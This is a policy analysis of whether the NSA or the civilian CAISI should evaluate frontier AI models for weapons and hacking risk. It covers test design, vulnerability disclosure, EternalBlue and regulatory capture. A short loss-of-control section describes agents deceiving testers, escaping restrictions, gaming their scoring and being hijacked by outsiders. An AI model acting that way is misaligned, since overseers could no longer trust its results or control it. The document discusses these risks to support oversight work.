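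In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and flagged no harmless questions. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The tests used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These figures allow a rough check on the claim of no false alarms. If every error was a missed weapons question, nearly three quarters of the prompts must have been about weapons, which leaves about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier that flags 3.7% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. Real users have far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones, so even a small error rate could produce many false alarms.

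Anthropic found false positives when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. During a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system that summarized several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

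The published figures measure how well a filter recognizes dangerous conversations. They don't show how much Claude knows about bombs, since a model that knows a great deal could still have an excellent filter. Anthropic's announcement gives no results from the year of attacks, and the detailed results may well be classified.

The nuclear case strongly supports using people with clearances but only weakly supports putting the NSA in charge, because the bomb designers work for the Energy Department's laboratories. The NSA would have to borrow their knowledge, just as CAISI does. The laboratories also have the computers. Hoagland told senators in *Hoagland opening statement* that El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, can perform 2.79 quintillion calculations a second. Horizon notes that the department's supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. If a developer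 lets a laboratory install a copy of its model there, the laboratory can test it without the secret questions or answers leaving the building.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Unlike in bomb design, much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in scientific journals. A novice usually lacks the practical skill to make an experiment work. Testers therefore need laboratory scientists to write realistic questions and to show how well a human would do.

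To test its early 2025 model, OpenAI rewrote 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the model scored at most 28%. OpenAI needed the scientists' scores to judge whether 28% was alarming. It obtained other questions from SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific, two outside organizations with biosecurity expertise.

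Models have since improved enough to make many such tests too easy. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, according to outside reviewer MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. The question now is whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and run more evaluations with human participants. Either kind of agency would need time and money to recruit and supervise participants.

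CAISI has a team for chemical and biological risks, and its interagency taskforce includes the National Institutes of Health and the national laboratories. Some of the work may require clearances. NIST has advertised at least one job requiring a clearance for sensitive compartmented information, which covers intelligence sources and methods. But many of the people who could help have never held a clearance and don't need one to judge a laboratory procedure.

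The chemistry benchmark DualChem is an example of what CAISI can do with such people. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it under a research agreement with CAISI announced in February 2025. CAISI chose the subject, experts selected 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous because a method for making a useful substance may also make a harmful one. Scale keeps them private so developers cannot train on them.

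Scale tested about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was. Even when the models recognized a possible harmful use, they usually answered anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. A high score does not prove that a model could guide someone through making a weapon, but the refusal results identify a specific fault that developers can fix.

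The classified benchmark would miss all of this because it assesses only cyber capabilities, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. The gap may be small for general-purpose models, since one that excels at hacking is often strong in biology too and could come to the government's attention anyway. Even then, the order does not require anyone to test the model's biological capabilities.

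Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a sudden advance in biology like the one Mythos brought in hacking, though many experts doubt it. If it happens, the government will need biologists within days. The NSA could call on other agencies for them, but it would start with a test designed to assess hacking.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. To test for this, evaluators let AI agents work on long tasks and look for signs that the agents deceive, try to escape restrictions, or cheat to get a better score. Evaluators need isolated computers and detailed records of what the agents did. They may also need the developer to explain how it trained the model.

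Most of the experts on these questions work at AI companies, universities and independent groups such as METR, which has tested Anthropic's models. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain. A tester that knew a lot about computer security but little about how models learn could easily misread such an incident.

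The classified benchmark does not measure the risk of losing control of AI agents, but both kinds of agency can help test for it. CAISI has a team that studies how outsiders can hijack agents and how agents exploit flaws in the way they are scored. The NSA has long experience of detecting intruders, which should help testers notice an agent that leaves its permitted area. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in which agents take significant actions their users did not intend (NSA, 2026). The guidance partly covers accidents during evaluations, because an agent in a hacking test may attack a real system.

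### Measurement and outside help

NIST's oldest expertise is in accurate measurement, which AI tests need. If a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions drawn at random from a much larger set, its success rate on the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. A government that sets a threshold at 75% could therefore misclassify the model by chance.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), shows how to estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in a score. CAISI has also drafted a guide to running automated benchmarks. In August, NIST asked people who conduct evaluations and businesses that have to rely on the reports to comment on another draft. The NSA employs many mathematicians who could do similar statistical work, but NIST's advantage is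 that outsiders can point out a mistake in its method before an agency uses that method to make a decision.

Outsiders can also supply tests through the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a public project that NIST announced in July 2026. Researchers submit an original dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform on it. Developers can submit models and see how they compare with others. Researchers and NIST withhold the test data from developers so that they can't train on it. The first three tasks involve interpreting images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST (2026), so the platform is currently a poor substitute for a weapons test. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks and add enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data, but Restricted Data would still have to be kept elsewhere.

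Civilian testing can also attract researchers who can't get a clearance or don't want the background checks and limits on what they may publish. CAISI has an office in San Francisco, near many of the companies. But its employees must be US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, so foreign researchers cannot join its staff, though they can contribute through outside organizations or public comments.

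### Money, staff and what they could change

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A research post that NIST advertised in December 2025 paid between $120,579 and $195,200. At the top of that range, CAISI's whole budget would cover about 50 salaries and leave nothing for benefits, computing or laboratory work. NIST had permission to hire quickly for one such post because of a "severe shortage of candidates", but by the end of September 2026 none of CAISI's six teams was hiring.

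The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST has been filling in since. Companies may hesitate to share an unreleased model with an office whose leadership and instructions keep changing, and a larger budget alone would not solve that.

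Less is public about the NSA's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. When General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced it in 2023, he said it would use foreign intelligence to develop best practices and evaluation methods for AI security, according to The Blaze's *NSA to launch AI security center to oversee development and integration*. The center's main purpose was to help the military and its contractors use AI safely. It has since worked with CAISI on evaluations and helped study how to run commercial models on the most secret government systems. The NSA's budget is still classified. The agency has avoided the deepest cuts, but the Brennan Center says a political purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could make the testing harder to coordinate.

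Congress could fix much of CAISI's weakness by paying for more staff, computing and clearances. Instead of getting more clearances, CAISI could use organizations that already have them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and technical staff. The NSA could hire biologists and chemists. It could also publish some of its methods, as it did with the October guidance, but it could not open its classified benchmark to general criticism without spoiling the test.

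CAISI can't easily buy the knowledge that the NSA gains by spying. The NNSA shared some of its nuclear knowledge by turning it into a list that uncleared engineers could use. The NSA could similarly write hacking exercises based on techniques it has seen or used, but it would have more reason to hesitate than the NNSA did, because foreign governments might learn from a realistic exercise which weaknesses to repair.

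## When should outsiders believe the evaluator's verdict?

Outsiders have good reason to believe a verdict if they can check it, or if the agency would lose something by giving a false one. Nobody outside the government can check a classified verdict from the NSA, and the agency might sometimes gain from a false one because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. Nobody has shown that it misreported a test of an AI model. But it has kept software flaws secret for years so it could use them, and in 2017 criminals used a hacking tool stolen from it to attack computers around the world.

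### How a dual mission could distort a verdict

Suppose the NSA's testers find that a new model can break into a common make of router by a method nobody has published. If they tell the model's developer and the router's manufacturer, the developer may train the model to refuse such requests, and the manufacturer will probably fix the flaw. Either step would protect American users but could deprive the agency of a way into foreign networks. The testers' superiors might therefore clear the model, or report its score without the method.

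The agency could also choose a threshold to suit itself. With a high threshold, it could let a model through without drawing attention to what the model can do. A low threshold would make more models eligible for the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409, so an agency that wanted new hacking tools might exaggerate how dangerous models are. This would delay developers more than it would endanger the public, but outsiders would learn little from the "covered" label if nearly every new model had it.

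Thirty days is also long enough for the NSA to use a model in its own operations. The framework was still secret in September, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agency may do this while testing the model.

The NSA also has a strong reason to test carefully, because foreign hackers may use similar models against American networks. Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test, not an outside breach (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). An agency that underestimated such a model would endanger its own secrets. However, the NSA could assess the model accurately and still tell the public less than it knew.

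### The NSA's use of frontier models

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August. This was also presidential policy, which NSPM-11 had set out in June. According to Defense One, Kosiba did not say which models the agency was using or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. He added that people would always check that the agency's use of the models complied with surveillance law.

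The NSA already had Mythos by April. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) could not establish how the NSA was using the model, but found that most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the Financial Times later reported that the NSA had begun the same way, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's systems, and then started to explore offensive uses. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model to its needs. One person close to the arrangement thought Mythos would help the agency get into networks in China and Iran, but it was unclear whether the NSA had used it in a live operation, according to TechSpot's summary of the same report. Semafor went further, writing that the NSA was apparently using Mythos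 for offensive purposes.

In August, The New York Times described the NSA's work with Mythos on Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks as experimental. It is well documented that the NSA wants frontier models and uses at least one. Anonymous officials say it uses the model to study foreign networks, but no named official has confirmed an attack.

The claim that the NSA wants to run the tests to get better hacking tools is an inference about motive. The agency got Mythos before the order existed, so it does not need the testing programme to obtain models, though the programme could give it new ones sooner.

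An official label can also conflict with what officials do. Axios reported that in April the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's products while arguing in court that they threatened national security. There may be a legal explanation, but a company that saw this conflict would have reason to doubt the label.

### Flaws the government keeps

The best evidence of how the NSA handles such conflicts comes from ordinary software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so it has had zero days to fix it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the procedure by which the US government decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own use. The government created it in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, describes the steps:

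1. The agency that finds a flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their own work.
3. If the agencies cannot agree, they vote.
4. If they vote to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If they vote to keep it, they reconsider every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting it.

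The voters include the CIA, the NSA and Cyber Command, which use flaws, and departments such as Homeland Security and Energy, which are more concerned with defence. The NSA also serves as the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy. Under the White House's 2017 version of the rules, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, the government should disclose a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. It can also compromise, for example by limiting how its hackers use the flaw or telling some organizations how to protect themselves without revealing it.

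The process has large gaps. It does not apply to flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government on similar terms. Most of it is policy rather than law, so a president can change it and need only notify the congressional intelligence committees. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA internally reviewed the flaws it held without properly involving the other agencies.

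In November 2015 the NSA announced that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it found. Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) reports that vendors had already fixed some of the others and the agency had withheld the rest for national security reasons. But current and former officials told Reuters that the agency often used a flaw in its own attacks before disclosing it (The Japan Times, 2015). EFF, which was suing for details of the disclosure process, noted that on the day the NSA released the figure, the government asked a court to keep those details secret.

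The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, published as the Biden administration was ending, gave the first official count of disclosed flaws, 39 in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these were flaws the government had decided to withhold in earlier years and then reconsidered. The number of flaws it still withholds is secret. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the disclosed flaws the makers fixed, although a law requires them to report it.

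### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in some versions of Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a 2017 Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald. One former employee called the intelligence it collected "unreal". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. Another former employee recalled that the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable if a target had discovered the tool and turned it against the United States.

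In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency learned that the group had one called EternalBlue and warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. On May 12 criminals used EternalBlue in an attack called WannaCry, which encrypted the data on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. It disrupted British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and Brazilian tax offices. The victims could have avoided some of the damage by installing Microsoft's fix, but Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, complained that no senior official had publicly stressed how urgent it was to do so.

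Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, infers from the five years of use that the NSA discovered the flaw after the 2010 process began. If so, the agency may have made the original decision alone, since other agencies played little part until 2014. EternalBlue would also presumably count today as a flaw that the NSA disclosed, so the 91% figure is compatible with long periods of secret use.

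Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". The agency can't collect foreign intelligence from computers without some way in, and its targets would keep hacking even if it disclosed every flaw. The public knows what WannaCry damaged but not what the NSA learned in the five years it kept the flaw secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the secrecy was justified. But the case shows that an agency with a dual mission may knowingly leave its own country's computers at risk.

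The conflict may arise more often with AI. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026), Melissa Hathaway warns that models find flaws at unprecedented speed and scale, which increases the tension between offence and defence. Anthropic says that Mythos found thousands of zero-days. If the NSA found even several hundred with such a model, the agencies could hardly debate each one for five days. Also, the process covers flaws in products, and a model's skill at finding flaws is not obviously a product flaw, so the NSA might be able to keep that skill secret without a vote by the other agencies.

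### The proposal to split the NSA

In August 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, Obama appointed the President's Review Group to examine the government's surveillance. That December, the group recommended moving the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, out of the agency. It feared that staff who had found a way into a system would be reluctant to see anyone repair it. It also thought that senior managers noticed successful spying more than steady defensive work, and a range of experts had told it they doubted the NSA's commitment to defence.

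The group would have preferred to move the defenders to the Department of Homeland Security but expected Congress to resist, so it proposed a new agency for them within the Defense Department but outside the intelligence chain of command. The group also wanted the government to use zero-days only rarely and briefly, and different people to lead the NSA and Cyber Command. The White House rejected separate leaders before it had the final report, and one officer still holds both posts.

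In February 2016 the NSA did the opposite of what the group had advised about defence and merged its spying and defensive directorates. Its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, said the new structure would "consolidate capabilities and talents" (NSA, 2016). The defensive directorate had about 3,000 people and the spying one about eight times as many, according to emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016), which quotes the Washington Post. Some of the defensive staff feared that companies would stop cooperating with them. Peter Swire, a member of the review group, said he hoped the NSA would explain how it planned to keep rebuilding companies' trust (Volz, *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations*, 2016).

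Three years later a new director, General Paul Nakasone, partly agreed with the critics. He thought the reorganizations had made the agency lose its "emphasis on cybersecurity", according to CyberScoop's *NSA to establish new Cybersecurity Directorate to boost defense*. His Cybersecurity Directorate, which opened in October 2019, gave defence more prominence, but he designed it to unify defence with foreign intelligence rather than separate them.

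### The case for attackers as testers

The NSA's experience of breaking into networks is also an argument for letting it test models. A tester without that experience might give a model a high score for a trick that any competent administrator would block, or miss the importance of a small step that makes a larger attack possible. Supporters of the 2016 merger made a similar argument about networks. *The NSA must adapt to survive the Digital Age*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, argued that good defence relies on good offence. Representative Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought the line between the two missions had almost disappeared. The review group accepted that experts learn from doing both jobs, but thought they could share those lessons across two agencies.

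The NSA also reports some flaws that would be valuable for spying. In January 2020 it reported a Windows flaw that let an attacker forge the digital certificates by which computers recognize websites and software companies. A spy could have used it to pass off malicious software as genuine. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, urged everyone to install the fix (Ziring, *A Very Important Patch Tuesday*). The agency had reported flaws to Microsoft before, but this was the first time it let the company credit it publicly (Dark Reading, *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA*). Anne Neuberger, who led the directorate, called the new openness "part of building trust" (Bekker, 2020).

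Such a disclosure is more convincing than a promise because the agency gives up something it could have used. But the NSA chooses which disclosures to publicize, so one example can't show how often it puts defence first.

### How much would hiding matter?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. A tester catches 90% of them, or 18, and never mistakes a safe model for a dangerous one. If it honestly reports all 18, it clears the other 82, of which two are dangerous. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 2 in 82, or 2.4%.

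Now suppose that the tester hides a third of what it finds. It reports 12 dangerous models and clears 88, of which eight are dangerous, so the chance rises to 9.1%. An honest tester that caught only 60% would produce the same result. The general formula is:

effective detection rate = detection rate × (1 − hiding rate)

In this case, the effective detection rate, *d*, is 0.9 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.6. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

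| Share of findings hidden | Dangerous models reported | Dangerous models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Honest tester with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2 | 2.4% | Catches 90% |
| One sixth | 15 | 5 | 5.9% | Catches 75% |
| One third | 12 | 8 | 9.1% | Catches 60% |
| One half | 9 | 11 | 12.1% | Catches 45% |
| All | 0 | 20 | 20% | Catches none |

If a civilian agency caught 75% of the dangerous models and reported them all, a security agency that caught 90% would be the better choice only if it hid less than a sixth of what it found. This comparison treats all dangerous models alike. But an agency would have most reason to hide the abilities most useful for attacks, so hiding even a small share of its findings could do a lot of damage.

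Outsiders can't observe how often a tester hides its findings. They would see 12 reports whether the tester was the expert that hides a third of its findings or the honest one that catches 60% of dangerous models. Even if all eight unreported models later caused harm, outsiders could not tell from that number whether the tester had been dishonest or less skilled. To find out, they would need a leak, access to the agency's records, or a second tester evaluating the same models.

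### One official who sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It says this weakens the programme's credibility because no outside expert can catch a mistake. The director works on the threshold with the Treasury and CISA, but neither can overrule the final determination, and all three answer to the same president. The Federation wants independent assessors with security clearances to examine the standard.

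The objection would apply to an honest director too. Someone who chose a threshold may be slow to notice that it is wrong, since every model just below it will appear safe. If a separate body applied the standard, its staff might notice odd results and ask about them.

Giving assessors security clearances would not by itself make their conclusions easy to interpret. The President's Review Group wrote that it knew of no flaw created by the US government that exposed users of common commercial software to "criminal hackers or foreign governments". The literal wording does not rule out a back door that only the NSA could open, which was the main suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG.

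### What to publish, and for whom

Publishing results lets outsiders check an evaluator, but it can also help attackers or spoil the test. How much to publish depends on who needs the information.

| Audience | What publication would let it check | What publication could give away |
|---|---|---|
| The public and Congress | Whether the agency tests what it should and treats companies alike | Which available models are best at hacking |
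| Developers | Whether a faulty test produced their score, and where their safeguards fail | How to score just below the threshold; rivals' plans |
| Researchers | Whether the method is sound and the results repeatable | Test questions, which may enter training data; attack techniques |
| Allied governments | Whether their own testers get similar results | Intelligence methods, if an ally leaks them |

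The public needs the least detail. The government could publish the number of models it tested, the number it designated and a general description of the threshold without telling attackers much. But such totals may be hard to get, judging by the software process. The law required public reports on disclosed flaws going back to 2018, but the first one covered only 2023.

The government can give developers their results privately, without publishing them. Budd (2026) takes the order to mean that the NSA's director decides whether developers receive them. A developer that knows only whether its model passed can't fix a specific fault or show that the test was wrong. There is still a case for withholding the exact threshold, because a company could adjust a model to score just below it.

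Researchers gain most from detailed findings. In his letter about the halt to CAISI's reports, Budd argued that publishing findings helps later researchers and improves the whole field. He added that it also helps users directly. For example, businesses could consider the security weaknesses CAISI had reported in DeepSeek's models before adopting those models. Budd did not want to exclude the NSA, and thought that it and CAISI would help companies more by working together.

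He was writing when governments had only recently begun to publish evaluations. In May, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of software flaws, noted that two government institutes had published evaluations of frontier models within about four weeks. It warned that these early cases were already setting the rules for who gets advance notice of a finding, with little input from the people who handle reports of flaws.

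An evaluator can help protect its tests by publishing the method and a few sample questions, then releasing the rest once it has replaced them. Delaying publication matters more for attack techniques than for statistics, because the techniques may work for years if nobody repairs the underlying flaws. The evaluator can show allied governments more in confidence. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they run their own tests than if they only read the American results.

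Budd cites no survey for his claim that AI companies trust NIST's experts. The review group's evidence of distrust in the NSA came from discussions with experts. Neither offers a poll comparing the NSA with NIST as a tester of AI, so their accounts are weak evidence of whom the wider public would believe.

An evaluator that has to withhold a finding can still prove later that it didn't change the finding in the meantime. *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a report by the software security company Sonatype, describes a method for this, called a hash commitment, in connection with flaws that Anthropic had found but not disclosed. A program turns a document into a short fingerprint, which the document's owner publishes immediately. Nobody can work out the document from the fingerprint, and any change to the document would produce a different fingerprint. When the owner releases the document, anyone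 can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. The evaluator would need to add random text to a short verdict such as "dangerous", or outsiders could guess the verdict by trying a few likely words.

The NSA or CAISI could commit to its tests, threshold and findings in this way before a model's release. Neither could then change a verdict undetected after the model had caused trouble. But a fingerprint proves only that the document existed and stayed the same. If the testers had left one of the model's abilities out of their report because they wanted to use it, the fingerprint would still match.

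## Who can capture a civilian evaluator, and who can capture a security one?

AI companies, stronger agencies and politicians could each capture either kind of evaluator, though by different means. CAISI needs the companies' consent, the security agencies' expertise and the White House's goodwill. The NSA has more money and staff, but it wants the companies' products, its parent department is fighting one of them in court, and it can use classification to hide favours. There is stronger public evidence of political pressure than of capture by companies. An agency can also coerce a company. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused a contract term, and two courts disagreed about whether this was lawful.

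### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires the regulation it lives under and shapes it for its own benefit. This happens because each company has much more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of testing costs each of five developers $40 million and saves 100 million computer users $5 each. The users together gain $500 million, more than the $200 million the developers lose, but $5 is too little for any one user to hire a lobbyist.

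Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where railways were weaker competitors. That fits the theory, but showing that a rule benefits a group doesn't prove that the group obtained it.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and worked for it. Carpenter and Moss think capture is usually partial and often preventable. In the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which officials adopt the views of people they admire, resemble or meet often. This is hard to prove because nobody has to offer a bribe or a job.

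Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that an agency's independence can depend as much on features such as the source of its money, the jobs its officials take afterwards, and whether another agency can overrule it as on whether the president can fire its head. Lawyers had mainly looked at the last of these. In 2009, Eric Biber described how an agency with several goals favours the one that is easiest to measure or has the strongest supporters, even without outside pressure, as the Forest Service long favoured timber over wildlife. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed the reactors it promoted, also fits his account. Both scholars rely on the histories of particular agencies, which are better evidence of how capture happens than of how often it happens.

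### Capture by the companies

CAISI can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, so a harsh finding could lose it access to the next one. It also recruits from a small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for the companies or could earn more there. Paul Christiano, for example, who became its head of AI safety in 2024, had led a research team at OpenAI. Such people know where to look for a model's weaknesses, but they are also the kind of officials Kwak described.

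OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A company might do so because it wants competent testing, or because it prefers this tester to a stricter one. We cannot tell which from the request alone. The December deadlines require companies to hire their own auditors, who depend on the companies even more directly than the centre does.

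The halt to CAISI's reports shows how hard capture is to prove. The halt suits American companies, since apparently only assessments of Chinese models have appeared since June. But nobody has shown that a company asked for it, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard it is a reason to suspect industry capture, not proof of it.

The NSA doesn't need the companies' goodwill to survive, but it is their customer. NSPM-11, the president's June directive on the government's own use of AI, told intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, as Defense One reported. An agency negotiating for early access to a model might hesitate to offend the developer. Or it might use its director's pending decision on whether the model is covered to get better terms. The directive encourages agencies to buy from several suppliers. This reduces any one company's leverage, but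 agencies still have an interest in keeping their suppliers happy.

Personal ties are as likely at the NSA as at CAISI. General Nakasone, who announced the NSA's AI centre in 2023, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, about four months after retiring from the agency. The Anthropic engineers who reportedly worked inside the NSA on Mythos would also have had many chances to influence how its staff saw the model. None of this shows that the NSA has favoured a company. But if it cleared a supplier's dangerous model, competitors and reporters would have no published threshold to compare the decision with.

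### Capture by a stronger agency

A weak agency may adopt a stronger one's priorities because it needs the stronger agency's knowledge or permission. NIST accepted this kind of dependence in the 1989 memorandum, which let the NSA delay NIST's projects. CAISI is similarly exposed because it needs other agencies' secure facilities and cleared experts for some tests. Taking their advice isn't capture if CAISI's staff can judge it. But the staff would struggle to judge an NSA claim that a dangerous result was harmless if the NSA could not share its reasons.

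The NSA answers to the Defense Department, and its director also leads Cyber Command, which wants tools for attacking foreign networks. If the department's leaders pressed the NSA to influence a finding, the pressure could look like an ordinary order from a superior. CAISI at least belongs to a different department, so outside pressure on it may leave a record in letters, agreements or complaints between agencies.

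The danger is more than theoretical because Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who declared Anthropic a security risk, also oversees the official who would decide whether an Anthropic model is covered. There is no public evidence that he has interfered in such a decision, and the NSA has obtained exceptions to use Anthropic's models during the dispute. Those exceptions suggest that the department's leaders don't control everything the NSA does, but also that the NSA values the models.

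### Capture by political leaders

The administration fired CAISI's director within days of hiring him in April, which shows that the director's job depends on the administration's continued approval. The next director will presumably keep this in mind. The Associated Press gives no reason for the firing, so it is not evidence that he was punished for a finding.

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI's staff now answer informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, which would combine political capture with capture by companies. An informal reporting line makes this harder to detect, because officials can ask for a report to be softened without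 issuing a written order.

Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence matters because companies and other agencies can easily ignore a small centre without a permanent director. A White House office could also help it get models from reluctant developers. But the same office could take those resources away, and the centre's findings would be less credible whenever they suited the president.

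David Sacks, a venture capitalist, influenced the rules for testing after he left his White House post. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, he played a key role in persuading Trump to hold back the executive order in May, before the cut in the review period won him over. Some AI developers also donated large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

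The reports are evidence that Sacks had influence, but not that a company bought the change. Trump had his own objections to a long review, and a shorter one could be good policy if testers can do the work in 30 days. The Brennan Center worries more broadly that Sacks or others close to Trump could intervene again when a regulator delays a particular model. That would be more serious than arguing over a general rule, because one company would benefit and the public might never hear of it.

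Security agencies are no safer from politicians than civilian ones. In April 2025 Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, the director of the NSA, after the activist Laura Loomer accused Haugh of disloyalty and urged Trump to dismiss him. Executive Order 14409 now gives Haugh's successors the final say on which models are covered.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a contract, not a test. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

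If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that this would have meant the company was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

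Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then designated the company under two laws, so it had to sue in two courts. In September, Anthropic was still the only American company with such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

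The Pentagon's case rested mainly on a memorandum by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who was negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and inner settings, and he cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. Michael doubted that the military could rely on the software to keep working. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, since a commander can't negotiate terms during an operation.

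On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but found that it had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing the government and had given it no hearing beforehand. The government's entire written rationale was four pages. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he mentioned only the risk from updates. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Although the government was treating Anthropic as a suspected saboteur, Michael emailed the company the day after the designation became final to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

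Lin's ruling also exposed a conflict of interest. The department's regulations required its intelligence undersecretary to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it instead, while bargaining with the company. He said a reorganization had given his office this responsibility, but the regulations had not changed. An agency that both buys and tests AI models could have the same conflict.

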